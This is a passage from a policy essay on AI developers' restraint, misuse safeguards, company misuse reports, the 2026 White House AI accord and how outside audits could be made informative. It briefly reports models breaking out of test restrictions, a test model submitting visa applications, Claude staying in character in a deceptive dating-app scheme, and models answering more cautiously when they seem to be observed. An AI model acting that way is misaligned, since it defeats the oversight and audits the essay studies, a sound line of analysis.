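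Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made its reputation especially valuable. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic starts a "Race to the Top" when it adopts a good practice, because job candidates and customers then ask its rivals for the same. He also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview supports him. The February decision shows that the mechanism has limits, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals hadn't followed its example.

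### Timing, rivals and missing cases

The table includes decisions that no earlier promise required, because they show what a company will do when it is free to choose.

| Case | Promise at stake | Cost of care | What the company did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025 | Report on each significant model | Up to three weeks' delay | Reported late | Outsiders noticed the gap |
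| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep its safeguards whatever rivals do | Customers lost to a careless rival | Added an exception | Company announcement |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Falling behind rivals | Removed the promise | Company announcement |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Public sales of its best model | Limited access | Company announcement |
| OpenAI, before July 2026 | Test and secure new models | Late releases | Kept to the schedule | Emails seen by a newspaper |
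| OpenAI, August 2026 | Halt if abilities are Critical | Research delays | Paused some training for two weeks | Company announcement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release only safe models | Eleven days of training and a delayed release | Paused, and held back GPT-6.1 | Company announcement, after a press report on the release |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | None | At least six weeks | Delayed pretraining | Chief executive's essay |
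| Both, December 2026 | None | Scientific credit | Kept findings secret | Joint statement |

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its models had broken out of their restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had also stopped using another model internally a few weeks before the August pause, after that model took unwanted actions. Anthropic acted before any known harm in April and, by Amodei's account, in November, though by then it had seen both its own models and OpenAI's hack real systems. So companies can act early, but the record is too short to show that they usually do.

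OpenAI and Anthropic both explicitly tied their retreats to rivals. Their restraint depended less on rivals, since neither company waited for an agreement before pausing. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and both companies have asked for help with anything longer. In September Altman discussed a joint pause with rival developers, while *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a company asking others to make it slow down. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. A developer that benefits from delay may ask for rules it doesn't expect to get, but these requests are consistent with the game. A company can be cautious alone for a few weeks, but it might lose its place at the frontier if it did so for a year.

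Most of the restraint that cost companies money was a response to models acting against instructions, not to misuse. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents but not pollution, and AI companies may likewise be working hardest on harm that people can trace to them. When a model escapes from a test, its developer faces subpoenas and bad publicity. The restrictions on Mythos Preview and the cryptographic findings are therefore more relevant to misuse than the longer list of pauses.

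The list may mislead because it contains only decisions that somebody made public. Companies like to announce restraint and have reason to keep quiet about risks they took. Suppose a company faces 20 costly choices and is careful in ten of them. If it announces nine of those ten, and outsiders discover three of the ten careless ones, the company appears careful in nine of 12 choices, or 75%, when the true figure is 50%. Some selection works the other way. Anyone can see a promise disappear from a published policy, while a company that quietly drops a product after a bad test result gets no credit. It is hard to know which bias is larger, but of the nine cases in the table, the one in which executives put the schedule ahead of a safety warning is also the only one that came out through leaked emails.

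## Testing whether company controls catch misuse

A pause or a delayed release does not prevent misuse of models already on sale. To prevent that, developers rely on several safeguards, each of which uses different information.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Customers agree to a list of forbidden uses | Any misuse at all, though the terms give the company grounds for a ban |
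| Refusal | The model declines a harmful request, judging by the conversation so far | Harm that shows only outside the conversation |
| Automatic monitoring | Classifiers (programs trained to recognise harmful text) check messages and look for patterns across accounts | Conversations the company doesn't keep, and a user's true purpose |
| Human investigation | Staff read flagged conversations and compare them with outside evidence | Anything nobody has flagged |
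| Account ban | The company closes every account it can link to an offender | New accounts that the offender opens |
| Identity check | The company confirms who a customer is | What the customer intends, and whether a thief is using the account |
| Access by tier | Only approved customers can use the most dangerous abilities | Misuse by an approved customer, and misuse for which a weaker model is enough |
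| Shared warning | Companies tell each other and the authorities about offenders | Developers that don't take part, and models that people run privately |

Refusals work best when users make their harmful purpose clear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from the previous nine months, describes an Iranian user building spyware to use on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the purpose was harder to see.

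Sometimes nothing in a conversation reveals its purpose. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters chatted with at least 25,000 real users, who paid to keep talking. Each chat looked like ordinary role play to the model. In a few of the chats that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

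Biology is harder still, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons. One researcher used Claude to catalogue venom molecules, including some that might become painkillers and others that paralyse. Anthropic designed its classifiers to let most of this work through. The company concludes that no classifier can permit the good uses of such research while blocking the bad ones, so it wants to offer the strongest biological abilities only to trusted users and to keep enough data to investigate those users. This is probably right, but keeping data exposes innocent customers' conversations, and confirming that somebody is a real scientist doesn't reveal what a government will do with the results. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, several of them in state programmes.

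Some evidence suggests that tiers reduce the help people get. A researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. It also found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Good safeguards could explain this, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, or attackers may have managed well enough with older models.

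### A million innocent suspects

Automatic monitoring, like mass surveillance, produces false alarms because very few of the people it checks are guilty. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a billion users, of whom 10,000 are malicious, and a detector that catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The detector finds 9,500 offenders but also flags about a million innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users are guilty.

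Whether this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. An innocent user who can't get an answer to one question loses little, so a detector like this may be good enough to block individual messages, but it's not nearly good enough to ban people. The company needs another check before banning anyone, such as a slower and more expensive model that reads the whole history of each flagged account. The table shows the results if this check catches 90% of the remaining offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent.

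| Stage | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 9,500 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| After the extra check | 8,550 | 10,000 | 46% |

Human investigators could plausibly work through the remaining 18,550 accounts. But 1,450 offenders have now escaped, and the table's figures are optimistic because they depend on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. Security researchers who write attack code for honest reasons, for example, could easily set off both.

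A tip from outside makes the detector's flags much more reliable. Suppose a journalist gives the company a list of 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to a propaganda network. The same detector would flag 95 of those 100 and about one of the other 900. The detector is no more accurate, but one in ten of the accounts it checks is guilty, rather than one in 100,000.

Anthropic's September report describes a real case in which a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic first identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Investigators can also learn a lot from a single account, as when one belonging to a French advertising agency led Anthropic to about 70 fake news sites.

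### What the companies have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have found. These reports show that the companies' safeguards have caught skilled, well-funded groups, though often after the harm was done.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a timeline of the Chinese state-linked attack on about 30 organisations. Each task had looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. By then, some of the break-ins had succeeded. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Defenders shouldn't count on such mistakes, since better models will probably make fewer of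 them.

Some of the cases in the September 2026 report did more damage. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media companies. Anthropic eventually banned both, but this couldn't recover stolen data. On the scale used here, these cases count as loss rather than instability.

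In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the most successful influence campaigns the company had reported so far. One was Russian and mostly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In May, during protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

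The Iranian campaign placed its articles in news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so OpenAI noticed the campaign late, even if it then acted immediately. The campaign's social media comments attracted little attention.

On a six-point scale of impact, OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Johnson notes that most earlier campaigns had scored 1 or 2. The scores measure how widely a story spreads, and they provide little evidence of whether it sways voters or how much AI contributed. The Russian centre's staff seem to have written most of its research themselves, and OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

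Developers have one advantage over social media companies, which usually see propaganda only once it is circulating. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and those updates exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly tied to Russia. Anthropic says it can sometimes see an operation while people are still building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live.

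Many campaigns fail to find an audience whether or not a company bans their accounts. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and drew little visible response. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread from a Chinese campaign against US data centres. Operators may be turning to fake institutions because fake accounts do so badly. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described banned accounts that had promoted a supposed community of experts.

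These cases can't be treated as a representative sample, because the companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable ones and not typical. Both companies also have interests in the subject. OpenAI, for example, needs data centres, so it benefits from a report on foreign opposition to them. That doesn't make the reports false, and outside investigators have confirmed parts of some of them.

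Undetected misuse is the larger gap because it leaves no record. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If its safeguards catch 95% of such accounts, there were about 876 in total, but if they catch only 5%, there were more than 16,600. The number of bans is the same in both cases, and it would rise if either misuse or detection increased. A better measure would start from cases that outsiders discovered independently. If the company had already banned 10 of 20 such accounts, it would probably be catching about half.

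### How Grok made thousands of sexualised images an hour

None of these difficulties explains the worst publicly known failure of 2026. In early January, X users were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or lingerie. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the targets included private individuals as well as public figures, and that some were children. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found thousands of these images an hour. Even at 1,000 an hour, each day of delay would have added 24,000 images.

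The company responded in steps:

1. At the start of January, X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) recounts.
2. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers.
3. On 14 January, it blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account on X to edit real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images by location wherever they were illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

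The warning relied on terms of use, the weakest safeguard. Limiting the tool to subscribers made offenders easier to trace because they had paid, but they could still misuse it in the same way. xAI didn't restrict what the model would do for all users until 14 January. Tsimitakis (2026) wrote in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* that the feature was reportedly still available in other applications even then. A block based on the user's location also doesn't protect a woman in a country that bans such images from a user in a country that doesn't.

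xAI could detect this misuse. Many of the images were publicly visible on X, and the request itself was the misuse, so the company didn't need to guess at a hidden purpose. xAI also added a block within about two weeks of the first warning. This looks much more like unwillingness to act than inability. The people in the photographs bore the harm, and most of them weren't customers who affected xAI's income.

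Pressure from regulators changed that. The UK's Ofcom opened an investigation and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. Authorities in California and the EU were also asking questions. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) described the new limits as a rare win for regulators, who had forced xAI to retreat. Bad publicity probably helped too, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the regulators. The threat worked far faster than the formal process, since Ofcom (2026) issued an update on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

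### Where banned users go

Even a company willing to stop misuse controls only its own models. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't sell its models, and banned the accounts. The operator returned within days. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

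OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that offenders "hop between models". OpenAI learned from a public Anthropic report that an influence operation using Anthropic's models involved the same people it had banned from ChatGPT the year before. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic tied the Central African radio operation to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's propaganda arm, and OpenAI found signs linking the same organisation to its Latin American case. Shared warnings help companies catch offenders who switch models, but companies had documented only about half of what they promised the White House on sharing information about risks.

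Company warnings and account bans can't stop someone from using an open-weight model on their own computers. One Chinese user of Claude, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutes, was building software to pick targets for attacks on air defences, with Taiwan as the default scenario. The user had also connected the software to a model they hosted privately on an internal network, and that model was still there after Anthropic closed the Claude account.

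Rivals can also train their models on answers from a careful company's model. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to improve its Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has lobbied against Chinese access to US technology, so its account isn't neutral. If the accusation is true, some of Claude's abilities have passed into models that lack Claude's safeguards.

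How much does one company's care achieve, then? A rough formula is:

reduction in total harm = *s* × *b* × (1 − *m* × *u*)

Here *s* is the share of all harm from this kind of misuse that would happen through the careful company's models, *b* is the fraction it blocks, *m* is the fraction of blocked users who go elsewhere, and *u* is how useful the alternative is to them relative to the original. In the table, *b* is set to 90% and *m* to 80%. All the figures are invented.

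| Kind of misuse | Company's share (*s*) | Usefulness of the alternative (*u*) | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages, which almost any model can write | 40% | 100% | 7% |
| Break-ins, for which other models are half as useful | 40% | 50% | 22% |
| Finding new flaws that only this company's model can find reliably | 100% | 10% | 83% |

So a developer could have excellent safeguards against fraud and barely change how much fraud there is. The formula may slightly overstate the developer's effect, because a banned criminal can move to a company that isn't monitoring for misuse, or to a private computer where nobody can monitor them. Investigators sometimes have good reason to observe an account before closing it, although the delay may harm victims.

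It also leaves out some benefits. Changing models takes time, and an operation that has to rebuild its tools may miss an election or be caught while rebuilding. Amateurs probably give up more often than professionals, which would make *m* lower for them.

Care makes the most difference in the last row of the table, which is also the kind of misuse with the clearest route to a financial crisis. The 83% won't last, because it depends on the alternatives being poor, and OpenAI needed only about five months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Once an open-weight model can do the same, *u* will be close to 100% and the careful companies' refusals will prevent very little, so anything defenders haven't repaired by then will be exposed.

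## Judging outside audits and the 2026 White House accord

Almost all the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from the companies that run them. An external auditor could check it, and six companies promised in September 2026 to hire one each. How much outsiders learn from such an audit depends on six questions:

1. Who picks the auditor? A company with a free choice can avoid the strict ones.
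2. Who pays? An auditor that hopes for next year's fee has a reason to please whoever pays it.
3. What may the auditor see? If it sees only documents that the company prepared, it will miss whatever they leave out.
4. Against what standard does it check? Without one, "adequate" means whatever the company and the auditor agree it means.
5. Who reads the result? Customers and regulators can't react to a report that stays inside the company.
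6. What follows a bad result? If nothing does, the company can ignore it.

An audit is informative only if a careless company is much less likely to pass than a careful one. Suppose 70% of companies have good safeguards, and an auditor passes 95% of those companies and 90% of the others. A pass raises an outsider's confidence that a company has good safeguards from 70% to only 71%. If the auditor passed 20% of the careless companies instead, a pass would raise that confidence to 92%.

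### What the companies signed

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed too, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

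1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
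4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that the idea for the accord came from a conversation involving Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft and Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Neither company signed it, although both had made the 2023 White House commitments.

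The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalties, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. Trump expects the companies to enforce it by "policing each other" because they have a lot to lose if something goes wrong, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Nuclear operators inspect each other, but the accord gives AI companies no way to do so. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions only regular meetings to agree on standards and best practices.

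The accord also covers misuse thinly. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not fraud, fake images or political persuasion, and its clause about hacking concerns models that act against instructions. An auditor who kept to the listed subjects could give a company a clean report while people were using its image generator to make fake nudes of strangers.

### The deadlines and the task force

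The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

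These dates leave little time for an audit. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor has 31 days before the board committee is due to meet, and the standards for the controls may not exist until the end of that month. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing. The first board reviews will therefore probably rely mostly on what the companies' own staff tell the directors.

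Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that those at the meeting commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

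That week the task force's leaders also told AI companies to report incidents promptly, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Jailbreaks are often the first step in misuse, so these reports could reveal information about misuse that companies now mostly keep to themselves.

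It is less clear what the task force would do about a company that reported late, since the accord gives it no penalties to impose. The government is a large customer of some of these companies, though, and could ask Congress for a law. Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's directors and not to the task force, whereas the nuclear industry's peer inspectors could take their findings to a regulator with the power to shut down a reactor.

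### How the accord answers the six questions

| Question | Under the accord |
|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The company |
| Who pays? | Unspecified, so presumably the company |
| What may the auditor see? | Unspecified |
| Against what standard does it check? | Whether the controls work "as intended" |
| Who reads the result? | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad result? | The company fixes the problem, and the committee oversees this |

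The fourth answer is probably the weakest, because a company that designs the controls also decides what they are intended to do. If a developer builds a monitoring system to catch one malicious account in ten, and it reliably does so, the system is operating as intended and passes the audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and an audit firm might assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of audit, so she would benefit from rules requiring accredited auditors. Reading the four layers confirms that the gap exists, but not that accreditation would close it.

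Supporters see the vagueness as deliberate and mostly useful. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety itself. Zuckerberg described it as a start that the whole industry could accept. Six rivals signed the short, loose text within about a week of the first conversation, and they almost certainly wouldn't have signed a detailed one that quickly. The accord also leaves room for Congress to turn the four layers into law later. But the Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The external auditor is potentially the most important addition, so the accord's value depends heavily on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that choose and pay them.

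### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

The best evidence on outside audits comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the pollution regulator in Gujarat has used private auditors, who visit a plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution and send the regulator a yearly report. Each plant chose its auditor, paid it and could replace it the next year.

This system already had more safeguards than the accord does. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, auditors had to be accredited and could not consult for the plants they audited. Each team could do at most 15 audits a year, and the regulator could in principle disqualify inaccurate auditors.

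Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. Of 473 plants, 233 moved to a new system and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system:

- the regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool of money
- other inspectors repeated a random 20% of the audits
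- in the second year, accurate auditors earned a bonus.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, but at most 41 of those complied. A plant with a clean report was therefore at most 44% likely to comply, compared with 41% for any plant, so the audits cost money every year but gave the regulator almost no information.

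Audit reports under the new system were statistically indistinguishable from the truth, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* The plants then polluted less. The difference was significant within six months, as *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) describes, and the state used the reports to enforce its pollution laws. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its rules for all such audits, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

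This is strong evidence against relying on accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules alone, because Gujarat had both and auditors still misreported. It shows less clearly which change mattered most, because the treated plants got all the changes at once. The repeat checks alone could have deterred lying. If an auditor falsified 15 reports, the most a team could do in a year, there was about a 96% chance that inspectors would recheck at least one.

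The experiment also had two advantages that the accord lacks. A regulator with the power to punish plants read the reports, which is probably why the plants cleaned up, and the auditors measured pollution itself. Under Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's auditors certified management systems instead, and emissions didn't noticeably change. Checking whether an AI company's controls are "operating as intended" is much closer to certifying management systems than to measuring pollution.

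### Financial audits before and after Enron

Environmental audits in one Indian state may be relevant to some of the world's richest companies. In a 2012 draft, Duflo and colleagues pointed out that corporate auditors and credit rating agencies, like the environmental auditors, report on the firms that pay them. The United States has tried a different way of dealing with this conflict.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both fees. Accounting firms were then largely self-regulated and reviewed each other's work. Deloitte, a rival firm, gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron collapsed.

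Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following summer. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the audited company still pays the auditor. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it replaced review by rival auditors with a public board that inspects auditors and can fine or bar them.

The inspections seem to have helped. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those the new board could inspect with those whose governments refused inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison is less conclusive than a random trial. Audits are still far from perfect. In 2023 the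 board's inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined, although they deliberately choose riskier audits.

The accord's fourth layer, a committee of independent directors, resembles part of this reform. But in financial auditing the committee works alongside published accounting rules, investors who read the auditor's opinion and can sue, and a public body that checks the auditor. Without these, the directors would judge their own company's audit largely alone, and most will know much less about AI than the staff who brief them.

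### What an AI auditor can measure

AI auditors can already test whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, or measure how often it refuses a fixed set of harmful requests. They can also read logs to see who had access to a model's trained parameters, and whether staff responded to an alert within the time the company had promised. Desai describes a new product from two US bodies that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

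An auditor could also measure how much misuse a company misses, which the companies' own reports can't show. It could open 200 accounts without warning the company, have them behave like known fraudsters or hackers, and count how many the company bans. If the company banned half, its true detection rate for such accounts would very likely be between 43% and 57%. The test would probably overstate how well the company catches real criminals, who may be cleverer than the auditor's imitations, but it would still measure results rather than procedures.

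Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit as a whole. Auditors can report that a model completed six in ten simulated attacks, but nobody has settled how many successful attacks should stop a release. They also disagree about how hard to search for an ability before concluding that a model lacks it.

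A model may also behave differently when an auditor is watching, a problem with no equivalent in a factory. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to give more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at an AI company. The average effect was small. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones don't. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models don't expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations can't reveal a problem before it happens.

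Auditors' access is hard to arrange. Amodei proposed in September to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them. Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports. It says it couldn't remove a finding just for being unfavourable, but outsiders can't easily tell why something was removed. One remedy is to let a second body, such as the task force, read the full version.

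### Changes that would make the audits informative

Checking the auditors' work would probably be the most valuable change. Both the Gujarat trial and the US reform included such checks, and the US reform seems to have improved audits even though companies still paid for them. Repeating 20% of audits would mean only about one a year among six companies, so a public body would have to repeat key tests at all or most of them. That is affordable with so few companies, but the public body would need staff who could earn far more at the companies.

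Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms can do this work and some already sell other services to the developers. The task force could still keep a short list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company and pay them from a fund that all six companies pay into. No company could then punish a strict auditor by hiring a different one.

The auditors would also need a standard that the company can't set for itself. For misuse, this could be a minimum detection rate for planted accounts, or a list of attacks that a model must refuse. The six companies could agree on these standards at the regular meetings they have promised. They would be tempted to choose easy ones, but a published number is much easier to criticise than the phrase "as intended".

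Finally, someone outside the company has to read the audit's results and be able to act on them. Publishing every detail would help attackers, so the full report could go to the task force and a summary to the public, with the auditor's name, scope of work, fee and main findings. Only a power to delay a release or impose a fine would require a law. A company that wanted people to trust its audit could publish the auditor's contract as soon as it signs, leaving out the security-sensitive parts.

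## Testing the case for leaving the rules to industry

Most of these changes to audits would give outsiders more control over the companies. People who want to leave the rules to industry think such control would do more harm than good. The strongest version of their case is that developers know most about their models and can correct a mistake within days, whereas a legislature is likely to write the wrong rule, keep it for years and shield the largest companies from competition. They also argue that courts, insurers and customers already punish carelessness, and that a government with power over AI may misuse it.

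### Who makes the case

On the day the companies signed the 2026 accord, President Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, as Basu reported. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who sat beside him, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Two months later he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hindered them, if they explained how they would limit the risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone can show that it causes serious harm, and that existing law should deal with most problems after they arise.

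In 2025 Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that year, proposed a form of co-regulation. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Because the plan relies on government oversight, an argument for it is not an argument for the accord.

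### Knowledge and speed

Developers often see misuse before anyone else, as OpenAI did when Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. They also have more money and expertise than most regulators. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) noted that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the whole budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. They also wrote that when Europeans gained a right to have some search results about themselves removed, governments lacked the means to judge the requests, so Google did it. By 2016 its staff were evaluating close to 600 a day.

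A company's ability to act quickly only helps if it is willing to act. xAI blocked Grok from generating fake nudes under pressure from regulators, although Ofcom's formal investigation moved much more slowly. In that case, the public benefited from both xAI's speed and the regulator's ability to threaten it.

The gap in knowledge between companies and government is also smaller than it was in 2020, at least in Britain, where a government institute produced some of the best evidence on Mythos Preview. And if companies see dangers first, that is a good reason to require them to report those dangers.

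Clark (then at OpenAI, later a co-founder of Anthropic) and Hadfield accept almost everything that defenders of self-regulation say about slow governments. They still reject self-regulation as a complete answer because nobody holds the companies politically accountable. They propose that governments set the results developers must achieve and license private regulators, which would compete for the developers' business. Every developer would have to hire one. For example, a government might set a maximum success rate for a list of attacks and let the private regulators work out how to test for it.

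The danger is that developers would hire the most lenient regulator, just as Gujarat's factories could replace a strict auditor. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about relying on private checks. They consider the private certification of medical devices a more hopeful example. Their plan would probably work only if the government often checked the regulators' work and took away the licences of bad ones, so the government would still need some of the expertise that the plan is meant to make unnecessary.

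### The risk of writing the wrong law

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Less than a year later, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could also become more capable by computing for longer when it answers, which made the size of the training run a worse guide to danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If Congress had put the same threshold in a statute, it would have been much harder to remove.

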